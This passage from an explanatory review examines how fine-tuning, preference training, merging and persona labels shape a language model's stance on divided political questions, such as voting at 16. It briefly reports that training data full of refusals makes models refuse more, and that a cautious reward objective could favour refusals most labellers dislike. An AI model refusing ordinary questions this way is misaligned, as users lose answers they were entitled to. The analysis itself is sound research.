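Comparisons also don't show how much each labeller cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone,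 even with unlimited data. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) construct a related case in which a compromise with the highest total benefit loses because it is never anyone's first choice.

The Borda theorem assumes that the developer draws pairs of answers uniformly, collects unlimited labels and uses a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. In practice, none of these conditions is fully met, so the theorem shows which way preference training leans but doesn't predict the exact ranking. For a question with only two stances, the Borda winner is the same as the majority's choice, so the theorem adds little.

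### An experiment with divided labels

Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement directly. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite ends of one of social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural-value dimensions. One question is about travel, and the choice between a fixed schedule and an improvised one reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. The other dimensions cover attitudes to authority, individualism, competition, long-term planning and indulgence.

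They chose a side of one dimension to favour and created three sets of labels. The favoured side won on every training question in the first set, 75% in the second and 55% in the third, with the remaining questions chosen at random. They did this for both sides of all six dimensions and trained a separate reward model on each set, producing 36 reward models, each trained on only 219 to 254 comparisons. They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.1 at eight values of β and tested the results on questions outside the training data, including some about work and family, two areas of life that the training data had left out entirely.

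The table shows the range of reward model results across the twelve combinations of dimension and side, followed by the language model's average default. The last two columns give the share of test questions on which the model assigned the favoured side a higher probability when the prompt included no perspective.

| Labels | Median reward gap | Training questions on which the favoured side scored higher | Default at β = 0.001 | Default at β = 0.2 |
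|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 97–100% | 92% | 52% |
| 75/25 | 0.03 to 0.26 | 92–100% | 93% | 58% |
| 55/45 | 0.01 or less | 52–82% | 70% | 47% |

Dierking and colleagues trained toward both sides of every dimension, so the model scored 50% on average before training. The averages stayed close to 50% with the strongest KL penalty (β = 0.2). With the weakest (β = 0.001), labels that favoured one side on three quarters of the questions had the same effect as unanimous labels. Even the 55/45 labels moved the default to 70%, 15 points above the share in the labels.

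The reward models explain most of this pattern. Those trained on the 75/25 labels scored the favoured side higher on at least 92% of the training questions, so their scores must have contradicted most of the minority labels. They had learned a general preference for one end of the dimension rather than the answers to particular questions. The language model was therefore trained on rewards that almost always favoured one side, even though a quarter of the labels had favoured the other.

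The reward gaps were much smaller than the formula for a perfectly fitted model implies. A 75/25 split should produce a gap of 1.10 and a 55/45 split a gap of 0.20. The measured gaps were at most 0.26 and 0.01, probably because each reward model trained for only six or seven steps. But a small gap can still have a large effect when β, the strength of the penalty, is small. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by 1.05, and even the largest median gap in the experiment, 0.50, multiplies them by only 12, which may not be enough to reverse a strong initial preference. When the penalty was fairly strong, the models mostly kept the side they had favoured before training, whichever side the labels favoured.

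The reward models trained on 55/45 labels scored the favoured side higher on about two thirds of the training questions on average. A language model that always took the higher-scoring side would get close to the 70% figure without being divided on any question. That figure is a share of questions, not of answers, so it doesn't measure how divided the model was on each one.

The labels were consistent within each question but disagreed between questions. The odds formula therefore applies only to the extent that the reward model treats the questions as repeated votes on one underlying value. The 75/25 results suggest that it largely did. With longer training, it might have memorised the contrary labels.

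Dierking and colleagues did not test an even split. If they had, the reward models would probably still have scored one side about 0.01 higher than the other on individual questions, with chance or the wording deciding which side. At β = 0.001, that gap would be enough to make the model nearly certain on many questions. Its answers would balance across the whole set because it would favour one side on some of these questions and the other side on the rest.

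Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and there is no estimate of how much they would vary across repeated runs. With unanimous labels, the default went from 96% at β = 0.005 to 86% at β = 0.002, then 92% at β = 0.001. Given swings of that size, the difference between 92% and 93% is not meaningful, and neither is the order of the three results at β = 0.2. The drop to 70% for the 55/45 labels is more likely to be real because it is larger and the reward gaps clearly explain it.

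The measurement method is a further weakness, because Dierking and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters "A" and "B", but the trained models often gave most of their probability to something else. With unanimous labels, the two letters together had an average probability of 0.41 at both the weakest and the strongest penalty, and only 0.13 at β = 0.1. Other measures support the main finding for those labels. Scoring the full text of each option gave a default of 97% at β = 0.001 and 58% at β = 0.2. When the models answered in their own words, a judge rated their stance 6.2 at β = 0.001 and 4.4 at β = 0.2, on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the favoured side. However, a third of the answers at β = 0.001 were malformed. Dierking and colleagues report no such checks for the 75/25 and 55/45 labels.

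## When does the model settle on neutral answers?

SFT on answers that all take a side shouldn't make a model neutral, because any probability the model gives to neutral answers is taken from the training answers, which raises the loss. If a model trained on both sides gives neutral answers anyway, the cause is normally something else. The model may have been neutral to begin with, or the data may have contained neutral answers that nobody counted. Labellers may have preferred a compromise, or the developer may have trained the model to predict a number. Merging two one-sided models could also produce neutral answers, though there is little evidence on this.

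A model can avoid taking a side on votes at 16 in several ways. It can refuse to answer, for example by saying that it has no political opinions. It can present the arguments about tax and life experience on both sides without choosing between them. Or it can give a neutral answer in the narrow sense, such as that the change would make little difference and either age is defensible. Many experiments count all of these as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, used a judge that gave the same label to answers that neither support nor oppose a position and answers that avoid the question. If that label becomes more common, it could mean that the model has become more informative about both sides or that it has stopped answering.

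### Models that start out neutral

Suppose a developer trains the mostly neutral voting-age model on 500 answers for and 500 against, and each update changes each stance's score by the full slope of the average loss. The model's answers would change as follows.

| Updates | For (%) | Neutral (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| 1 | 33 | 55 | 12 |
| 4 | 47 | 19 | 33 |
| 10 | 47 | 7 | 46 |

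Real updates are much smaller, so only the pattern matters here. The pressure against neutral answers is proportional to how common they are, so it weakens as they become rarer. A developer who stops training early will find that the model is still largely neutral, and may wrongly conclude that the opposing examples cancelled each other out.

A model may not need much data to get past neutral answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes fine-tuning one version of ChatGPT to lean left and another to lean right with only a few dozen instructions each, over ten epochs for the left-leaning version and five for the other. A smaller Llama model needed more examples. But each of these models learned only one side, and a model trained on conflicting examples might need more.

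Preference training does less to discourage neutral answers. If every comparison is between an answer in favour and an answer against, the DPO loss doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives to neutral answers. Evenly divided labels also leave the odds between the two sides unchanged, so a model that starts out 80% neutral can fit the labels perfectly and stay 80% neutral.

### Neutral answers in the training data

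Developers often mix stance data with general examples of how an assistant should respond, many of which may be neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues measured how two popular SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, affect a model's stances. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model generated.

The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and of Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They tested the models on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o estimated the stance probabilities, and the researchers averaged these for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand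 and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

WildChat and Alpaca were not designed to teach political views, but the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration shifted after training on each. After training on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of support rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance among the examples in each dataset that resembled the test questions, which was neutral in WildChat (72.3%) and supportive in Alpaca (67%).

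Most of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals rather than balanced discussions. In a random sample of 500 neutral examples, Bhatia and colleagues classified 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced, which suggests that about 45% of all the relevant WildChat examples were refusals and 27% were balanced. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, the model used in the original conversations. They don't report this breakdown for the answers of the models they trained, but a model that copied the data would refuse more often than it presented both sides.

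The change on immigration was nearly complete after roughly 500 of 6,000 training steps (9%). Neutral answers in a general dataset could therefore affect a model's stance well before training ends. If a developer combined the 1,000 voting-age answers with 1,000 relevant conversations like those in WildChat, about 36% of the combined answers would be neutral. A model that reproduced this mixture would appear to have partly averaged the two sides. The developer could find the cause by classifying the whole training set, including the parts not meant to be about politics.

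These results only loosely support the theory that SFT copies the balance of stances in its data. The averages cover 50 different questions, so they don't show whether a model took different stances on the same question. GPT-4o's uncertainty also affects them, because two answers it rates 50% supportive and 50% neutral give the same average as one clearly supportive answer and one clearly neutral one.

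### What preference training does to neutral answers

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training to their SFT models, using PPO, DPO and a third method called SimPO. SimPO has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer with that of the rejected one, and its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens and γ is the lead that the chosen answer should have. Here β only scales the comparison and is not the weight of a KL penalty.

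On UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, all three methods made the models less neutral. The table shows the change in each probability.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
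| | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

DPO moved probability from neutral answers to both sides, almost equally on abortion but mostly to opposition on the other two topics. PPO and SimPO moved nearly all of it to support. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is reasonable for most of the table but not for SimPO on climate action. They suspected the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback usually take similar stances and differ more in style.

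They tested this with the artificial pairs of supporting and opposing answers described earlier. The next table shows the results on immigration for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Preferred answer | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Opposing | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
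| | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

DPO replaced many of the neutral answers with answers on the preferred side, so a clear difference in stance can undo the neutrality that a model learned from WildChat. The effect was even larger on abortion, where DPO reduced the probability of a neutral answer by about 0.85 in both directions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its target lead, because the training signal fades once the chosen answer is far enough ahead. But DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so larger updates could explain some of the difference between the methods.

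PPO can also change a model's stances. When the starting model had been trained on Alpaca and the preference data favoured answers opposing immigration, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and DPO raised it by 0.26. The paper lists these same changes for both a Llama model and a Qwen model, presumably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model they belong to. In any case, the KL penalty alone can't explain why PPO had so little effect on the WildChat model.

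In some runs, training a model to oppose a position mainly made it neutral. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on answers opposing gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, SimPO reduced its support by 0.23 and raised neutral answers by 0.23, while opposition didn't change. On climate action, DPO reduced the same model's support by 0.37, and three quarters of that went to neutral answers. A likely reason is that both losses only require the chosen answer to become more probable relative to the rejected one. Training can do this by lowering the rejected answer's probability, and the lost probability can go to neutral answers, which appear in none of the pairs.

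Training on divided labels might have a similar effect if it makes each side's answers less likely in turn, leaving the neutral ones. These runs used one-sided labels, so they can't test this.

### When labellers on both sides accept a compromise

If the labellers also compare neutral answers with one-sided ones, a neutral answer can win even if it is nobody's favourite. Suppose half of them support voting at 16 and half oppose it. Each gives an answer on their own side a utility of +2, an answer on the other side −2, and a neutral answer +1. As in the standard reward model, the chance that a labeller chooses one answer over another is σ of the difference in utility.

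When labellers compare the neutral answer with the answer in favour, supporters choose the neutral one with probability σ(1 − 2) = 0.27, and opponents with probability σ(1 + 2) = 0.95. The labellers are evenly divided, so the neutral answer wins 61% of these comparisons on average and, by symmetry, 61% of its comparisons with the answer against. Supporters lose little by accepting the neutral answer, so they still choose it fairly often, while opponents gain a lot from it and almost always choose it.

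The best-fitting reward for the neutral answer is then 0.45 higher than the reward for either side. The table shows how often the best policy gives the neutral answer if the reference model gives the three answers equally often.

| Utility of the neutral answer | Comparisons won | Neutral at β = 1 | Neutral at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 61% | 44% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| −1 | 39% | 24% | under 1% |

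A neutral answer with a utility of 0, halfway between the two sides, only ties with them. Any higher utility gives it an advantage, which a weak KL penalty magnifies. Preference training can then undo the effect of SFT. For example, if SFT produced a model that was 49% for, 3% neutral and 48% against, preference training at β = 0.1 with a neutral utility of +1 would make it 74% neutral.

Labellers might give +1 to a neutral answer that describes both sides fairly but −1 to a refusal, in which case training would favour balanced answers and eliminate refusals. Neutral answers also do less well when labellers are unevenly split. If 70% of the labellers support voting at 16, the neutral answer wins only 47% of its comparisons with the answer in favour.

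The calculation also assumes that people sometimes choose the answer they like less. In the basic model that Siththaranjan and colleagues use for pooled labellers, each labeller always picks the answer with the higher utility. Half would then pick the neutral answer and half the one-sided answer whenever the neutral answer's utility was between −2 and +2, so the two would tie. Real labellers are inconsistent to some extent, but their inconsistency may not follow the σ formula.

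Some evidence suggests that people accept more than one answer to a contested question. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 prompts on topics where cultural, religious or regional background might affect their views. Each prompt had three answers, one intended to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

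This suggests that people don't see all positions other than their own as equally bad. It doesn't show that they would prefer neutral answers. Chua and colleagues didn't compare the stances, because the answers often failed to take the intended one. People can also find an answer acceptable without preferring it, and a majority here was only two people out of three.

A developer can also build a preference for compromise into the training objective. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, reflecting disagreement among labellers, and suggest optimising a score near the bottom of that range. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the most cautious version of theirs.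 On votes at 16, the cautious method would score each one-sided answer at about −2, because half the labellers strongly dislike it. Even a neutral answer with a utility of −1 would then win, so the method could favour refusals that most labellers consider poor.

### Predicting a number instead of an answer

Opposite examples cancel out in a model that predicts a single number and minimises its squared error. Suppose respondents rate their support for letting 16-year-olds vote from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and half choose 1 and half choose 5. Predicting the mean, 3, gives an average squared error of 4, whereas always predicting 1 or always predicting 5 gives 8.

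A language model trained with SFT's cross-entropy loss to write the rating as text should instead reproduce the split and never answer 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same contrast for reward models. They prove that least-squares regression on utilities converges to the mean over all labellers. One version of their method assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, so it can show that labellers are divided.

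In one of their tests, some options were worth either nothing or a large amount, depending on a coin flip that the model couldn't see. Their method correctly gave these options a wide spread of scores, while ordinary preference learning gave each a single score.

A numerical loss can also affect written answers if a developer uses it as a reward. Suppose half the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5. A judge rates the stance of each model answer on the same scale, and the model loses points equal to the squared distance between that rating and a randomly chosen respondent's. The model always loses 4 points for a neutral answer, but loses 8 on average for an answer at either extreme. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour neutral answers even though no respondent was neutral.

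### Merging models trained on opposite sides

A developer could also train one model on the answers in favour and another on the answers against, then average their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If both start from the same model and training changes them only slightly, the merged model's scores for each next word should be close to the average of theirs. Averaging the scores is the same as multiplying each word's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

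This kind of merging favours answers to which both models give a reasonably high probability. Suppose the first model is 90% for, 8% neutral and 2% against, and the second is the reverse. A model that reproduced their combined training data would be 46% for, 8% neutral and 46% against, but the merged model would be about 38.5% for, 23% neutral and 38.5% against. If each original model were more one-sided, at 94.9% for its own side, 5% neutral and 0.1% for the other, the merged model would be about 45% neutral. Merging could therefore make neutral answers the most common stance even when both original models rarely give them.

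The result also depends on how the two sets of weight changes relate. If they are exact opposites, averaging cancels them out and restores the original model, including its stance. If both models have learned to take a side and differ only in which side, averaging may keep the tendency to take one. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) finds that merging improves performance when the changes are similar in direction and fails when they conflict, but it doesn't examine stances.

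In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) merged two GPT-2 models, one trained on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. As they shifted the mixture toward the positive model, the text became steadily more positive and remained fluent. After "The movie was", the probabilities of positive words gradually rose and those of negative words gradually fell.

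A merged model that can still choose either a positive or a negative word is likely to write some reviews of each kind, which suggests that it mixes the two sentiments more than it hedges. Rofin and colleagues also found that adding the difference between the two models' weights to the original GPT-2's weights had almost the same effect as adding the difference between their next-word scores to its scores. This supports the approximation above, at least for an older model writing up to 30 tokens at a time.

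Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, compared merging models with training on mixed data. They trained pairs of Llama 2 models on opposite extremes of five qualities, including sentiment, politeness and formality, and merged each pair in various proportions. They also trained single models on data mixed in the same proportions. Each model continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and a classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. The average scores of the merged and mixed-data models differed by 0.036 for sentiment and by 0.051 across all five qualities.

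Like average stance scores, these figures can't distinguish neutral stories from an even mix of positive and negative ones. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis describe training on half positive and half negative data as a way to make a model neutral, but SFT theory predicts that such a model would write both kinds of story. The merged model could have the same average score but write many more neutral stories.

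Work on personality has a similar gap. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained separate Llama 3.1 models to score high or low on each of five personality traits, such as extraversion. The original model scored between each pair, and the trait shifted smoothly as they added more or less of one model's weight changes. But they merged models trained for different traits, never the high and low versions for the same trait.

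None of these experiments merged models with opposite political stances, and tone is an imperfect substitute for stance. A film review can be mildly positive, whereas an answer on lowering the voting age to 16 usually has to support the change, oppose it or avoid choosing. The merged models did not simply pick one side, but we don't yet know whether a merged model would hedge or mix the two stances on a political question.

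## What changes when each side is tied to a persona or system prompt?

When the prompt identifies the speaker, a model no longer has to split its answers to fit data from both sides. Suppose two personas each supply half of the 1,000 answers on votes at 16, of which 500 are in favour and 500 against, and every training prompt names the persona. Persona A argues in favour 95% of the time and persona B 5% of the time. Without the labels, the split is even, and the lowest loss the model can reach on the choice of side is 0.693. With the labels, the splits are 95/5 and 5/95, and the lowest loss falls to 0.199.

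SFT therefore strongly trains the model to use the label. A model that learns the link between label and stance perfectly will be almost one-sided under each persona. This isn't collapse, because its answers to each prompt have the same split as the training data for that prompt.

### The default without a persona

It is harder to predict what the model will do when the prompt names neither persona. If it treats such a prompt as coming from persona A with probability w, and otherwise from persona B, its chance of arguing in favour is

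0.95w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.9w.

Without a label, the model argues in favour half the time only if it gives both sides equal weight (w = 0.5). At w = 0.8 it argues in favour 77% of the time, and at w = 0.2, 23% of the time. Equal numbers of training examples don't guarantee equal weights, because no example shows the model what to do without a label.

Training data that ties each side to a persona doesn't determine which side the model takes when the prompt has no persona. In a very simple model, let the log-odds of arguing in favour be b + s under persona A and b − s under persona B. The best fit is b = 0 and s = 2.94, which means arguing in favour 95% of the time under A and 5% under B. If the model also uses b for prompts without a persona, it argues each side half the time by default. But if it has a separate score for those prompts, training never changes that score, and a model that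 used to argue in favour 80% of the time without a persona still does. Both versions fit the training data equally well. A real network uses mostly the same weights for prompts with and without a persona, so it will probably end up somewhere between the two.

The assistant's earlier character matters for the same reason. Developers have usually trained a chat model on many questions that name no persona, so a plain question about votes at 16 is closer to that training than to the new data. Suppose the earlier character has 80% of the weight and each new persona has 10%. If the model's earlier answers were 15% for, 80% neutral and 5% against, its new default is 22% for, 64% neutral and 14% against. A developer who tested only the default might conclude that the two sides had averaged out, even though the model could argue either one on request.

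Such a model lacks what *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) calls structural consistency. A simulation has structural consistency if its answers are accurate at every level of grouping, from whole populations down to narrow subgroups. For example, if 80% of younger women and 40% of older women support a policy, and the two groups are equally large, then 60% of women support it. A model could correctly give 60% for "a woman" but 95% and 55% for the two subgroups, which would imply 75%.

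Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer questions on abortion and unauthorised immigration as members of various demographic groups. Compared with a large 2020 US election survey, the answers were structurally inconsistent and severely underrepresented minority opinions within groups. The models were only prompted, not fine-tuned on the survey, so the result doesn't show what training with labels would do. But it is a good reason not to calculate a model's default from its answers under each persona.

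Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a group's most common opinion because training rewards accuracy. A model guessing the opinion of a random member of persona A's group will be right 95% of the time if it always answers in favour, but only 90.5% of the time if it reproduces the group's 95/5 split. This reasoning holds when developers reward a model for each correct guess, but not when they train it with the SFT loss.

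### Training with party labels

OpinionGPT, which Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik released in 2023, was an early attempt to keep opposing views apart in this way. They fine-tuned a model on answers from Reddit communities associated with particular political leanings, regions, ages and genders. Users could ask a question, select several of these groups, and compare the model's answers for each.

Stammbach and colleagues did the same for Swiss parties, using the Smartvote comments described earlier. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 93,000 comments covering 203 political issues, with the party named in every prompt. Their main method was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference training without a reference model. Its loss is

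SFT loss on the preferred answer − λ log σ( log [odds(y_w | x)/odds(y_l | x)] ),

where odds(y | x) is π(y | x)/(1 − π(y | x)) and λ is the weight of the comparison. As before, y_w comes from the named party and y_l from another.

The SFT part of this loss is lowest when the model reproduces the split of opinion within the party. The minimum of the comparison part also depends on what the other parties think, because their comments supply the rejected answers. The table shows how often the model would argue for a proposal if it minimised the comparison part alone. In this example, 70% of the party's comments support the proposal, and all the answers on each side count as a single answer.

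| Support in the party | Support in other parties | Model's answers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 82% |
| 70% | 40% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 34% |

In the last row, the model would usually argue against a proposal that most of the party supports, because the party is less enthusiastic about it than its rivals are. The SFT part pulls every row back toward 70%, so the effect depends on λ. This kind of training should be good at showing how parties differ, but it is not designed to reproduce disagreement within them.

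Stammbach and colleagues tested the models on 14 issues from the 2023 election that had not appeared in the earlier surveys. They first measured how much the wording of answers for different parties overlapped, from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.24 for the ORPO model, about half that of ChatGPT 3.5. Overlap was about 30% lower than ChatGPT's with plain SFT, and also when ChatGPT was given a few example comments. When asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, ChatGPT said yes for all four major parties. The ORPO model gave four different answers, including one for the centre-right FDP that schools are the cantons' responsibility. Low word overlap is only indirect evidence of different stances, since two people can make the same case in different words.

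They also used MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones. A higher score means a closer resemblance.

| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, prompt only | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 after SFT | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with example comments | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 after ORPO | 0.64 |

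Some of this gain could come from learning how candidates write rather than what they believe. The human evaluation is more informative about accuracy. An annotator with a degree in political science preferred the ORPO model's answer in around 60% of paired comparisons. Its advantage came from accuracy, as it won 60% of the 35 comparisons where the losing answer was inaccurate but only 44% of the 27 that were decided by nuance.

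The results support using labels to keep the parties' views separate, but they come from one annotator and a small set of issues. Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO and RLHF without tuning the settings, and neither produced satisfactory answers. In a preliminary experiment, they labelled comments as for or against instead of by party. The answers again looked more varied than those of a model without the fine-tuning, but the researchers did not evaluate this labelling thoroughly. Every prompt in the main tests named a party, so those tests can't show the model's default stance.

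### Does the model still need the label?

Once a model has been trained on a single position, naming that position in the prompt seems to add little. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, divided US politics into five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They placed 447 politicians on this scale according to which bills they had sponsored together, then turned the politicians' public statements into questions and answers. For each position, they fine-tuned a separate version of each of three models, which had 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. The system prompt told every version to stick to its political ideology without saying what it was.

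One study compared three conditions: the original model with the position named in the prompt, the fine-tuned model without it, and the fine-tuned model with it. With the prompt alone, the progressive-left and conservative-right versions differed by 4.2 points on an online political test, which was not statistically significant. After fine-tuning, they differed by 28.5 points with no position named. Adding the position to the fine-tuned model's prompt did not significantly improve the distinction between neighbouring positions.

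Paschalides and colleagues also had the models decide whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and compared the decisions with the records of real politicians. Naming the position made no significant difference overall, but it had large effects on some versions of Mistral 7B. It brought the progressive-left version closer to real progressives, from 1.12 standard deviations away to 0.13, but moved the right-wing version further from its real counterparts, from 0.96 to 2.54. Each version had learned only one position, so the label wasn't needed to select one from several, as it would be in a single model trained on all five.

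Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, found that the prompt still mattered a great deal when models imitated particular people. They converted recordings of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions into 1.72 million words of transcripts that named every speaker. They fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters to speak as the participants. One version of the data also tagged each turn with its purpose, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification.

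They measured imitation with two kinds of classifier trained on real speech. The fool rate is the share of generated turns that a classifier identifies as the intended speaker's. Attribution accuracy, a harder test, is the share that another classifier assigns to the right person out of everyone present. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system prompt for the version with action tags.

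| System prompt | Prompted only: fool rate | Prompted only: attribution | Fine-tuned: fool rate | Fine-tuned: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| No statistics on speaking habits | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| No description, examples or statistics | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| No meeting topics | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| No system prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

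Removing the whole prompt cut both of the fine-tuned models' scores roughly in half. Removing everything that described the speaker did not lower them, as long as the prompt still specified whom to play and what the meeting was about. A short label may be enough once a model has learned what the label stands for. The transcripts named the speakers in every condition, so the experiment did not test removing names altogether. The classifiers recognised people mainly by how they spoke, and a model could sound exactly like a school board member while taking the wrong side.

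### Why a label can protect the default

Labels may also limit how much a model's default behaviour changes during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with an unwanted trait, but added a system prompt that asked for the trait. When they removed the prompt, the models showed much less of the trait than models trained on the same data without the prompt. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" in its prompt learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed.

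Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The slope of the SFT loss shows how this could work for stances. Suppose a model is evenly split by default but already argues in favour 90% of the time when asked to speak as persona A. Training it on A's answers, which are 95% in favour, starts with a slope of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. Without the persona instruction, the slope on the same answers would be 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45, nine times as large.

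Labelling both sides would then be a poor way to give a model an even default. A model that started out neutral or in favour could learn to speak for either side when asked, and otherwise keep its old stance.

The two labels may also differ in how well they protect the model's default stance. Suppose persona A is "a campaigner for votes at 16", which the model already links to a stance, and persona B is "speaker 7", which it doesn't link to any. Under B's label, the model starts at 50% in favour and the training target is 5%, so the initial slope is +0.45, compared with −0.05 for A. Until the model learns to link "speaker 7" with opposition, training on B's answers could push its default toward opposing votes at 16, even though the data is balanced. This prediction still needs testing, because inoculation experiments have mostly dealt with traits that developers want to suppress rather than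 with two legitimate sides.

### One side throughout a conversation, or a fresh choice each time?

Two models can each argue both sides equally often across separate conversations, yet behave differently within a single conversation. Suppose a model has learned both personas, gives them equal weight by default, and has just argued in favour of votes at 16. If it uses that answer as evidence of which persona is speaking, persona A is now 95% likely, and the chance that the model argues in favour again is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%. If it chooses a persona afresh for each answer, the chance is still 50%, so it may change sides when a user asks a follow-up question.

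SFT on isolated answers doesn't directly teach either behaviour, because each example ends after one answer. Full conversations with the same speaker do teach consistency, since earlier answers help predict later ones. Consistency can be tested by comparing repeated answers within a conversation with answers from separate conversations.

Merrill and Srivastava came close to this when they checked whether simulated speakers voted in line with what they had said earlier in the meeting. The table shows the share of votes that GPT-5 judged consistent.

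| Model | Prompted, no tags | Fine-tuned, no tags | Prompted, with tags | Fine-tuned, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning improved consistency in two of the six comparisons and reduced it in the other four. The figures are rough, with standard errors of up to 0.20, and GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human judges only 71% of the time. Still, they are no evidence that fine-tuning a model to sound like someone also makes it keep to that person's position.

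Limited memory could explain some of the contradictions. The models' input included only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so a speaker's earlier argument may have been cut off before the vote. A system prompt that states the speaker's position would avoid this because it stays in the input.

The speakers kept their style better than their stance. Merrill and Srivastava found that attribution accuracy changed between the first and last tenths of each simulation by an average of 0.128 in the models that relied on prompts and 0.080 in the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, perhaps because the growing transcript looked more like their training data.

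### Consistency across issues

People's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated, and an even split on each issue doesn't show whether a model's are. Suppose persona A has a 95% chance of supporting each of two policies, votes at 16 and a rise in the minimum wage, and persona B has a 5% chance of supporting each. The table compares a model that picks one persona for both issues with one that chooses a side separately on each.

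| | Keeps one persona | Chooses separately |
|---|---|---|
| For both | 45% | 25% |
| For votes at 16 only | 5% | 25% |
| For a higher minimum wage only | 5% | 25% |
| Against both | 45% | 25% |

Each model supports each proposal half the time, but only one resembles the two groups. A developer simulating a survey would need to check these combinations as well as the split on each question.

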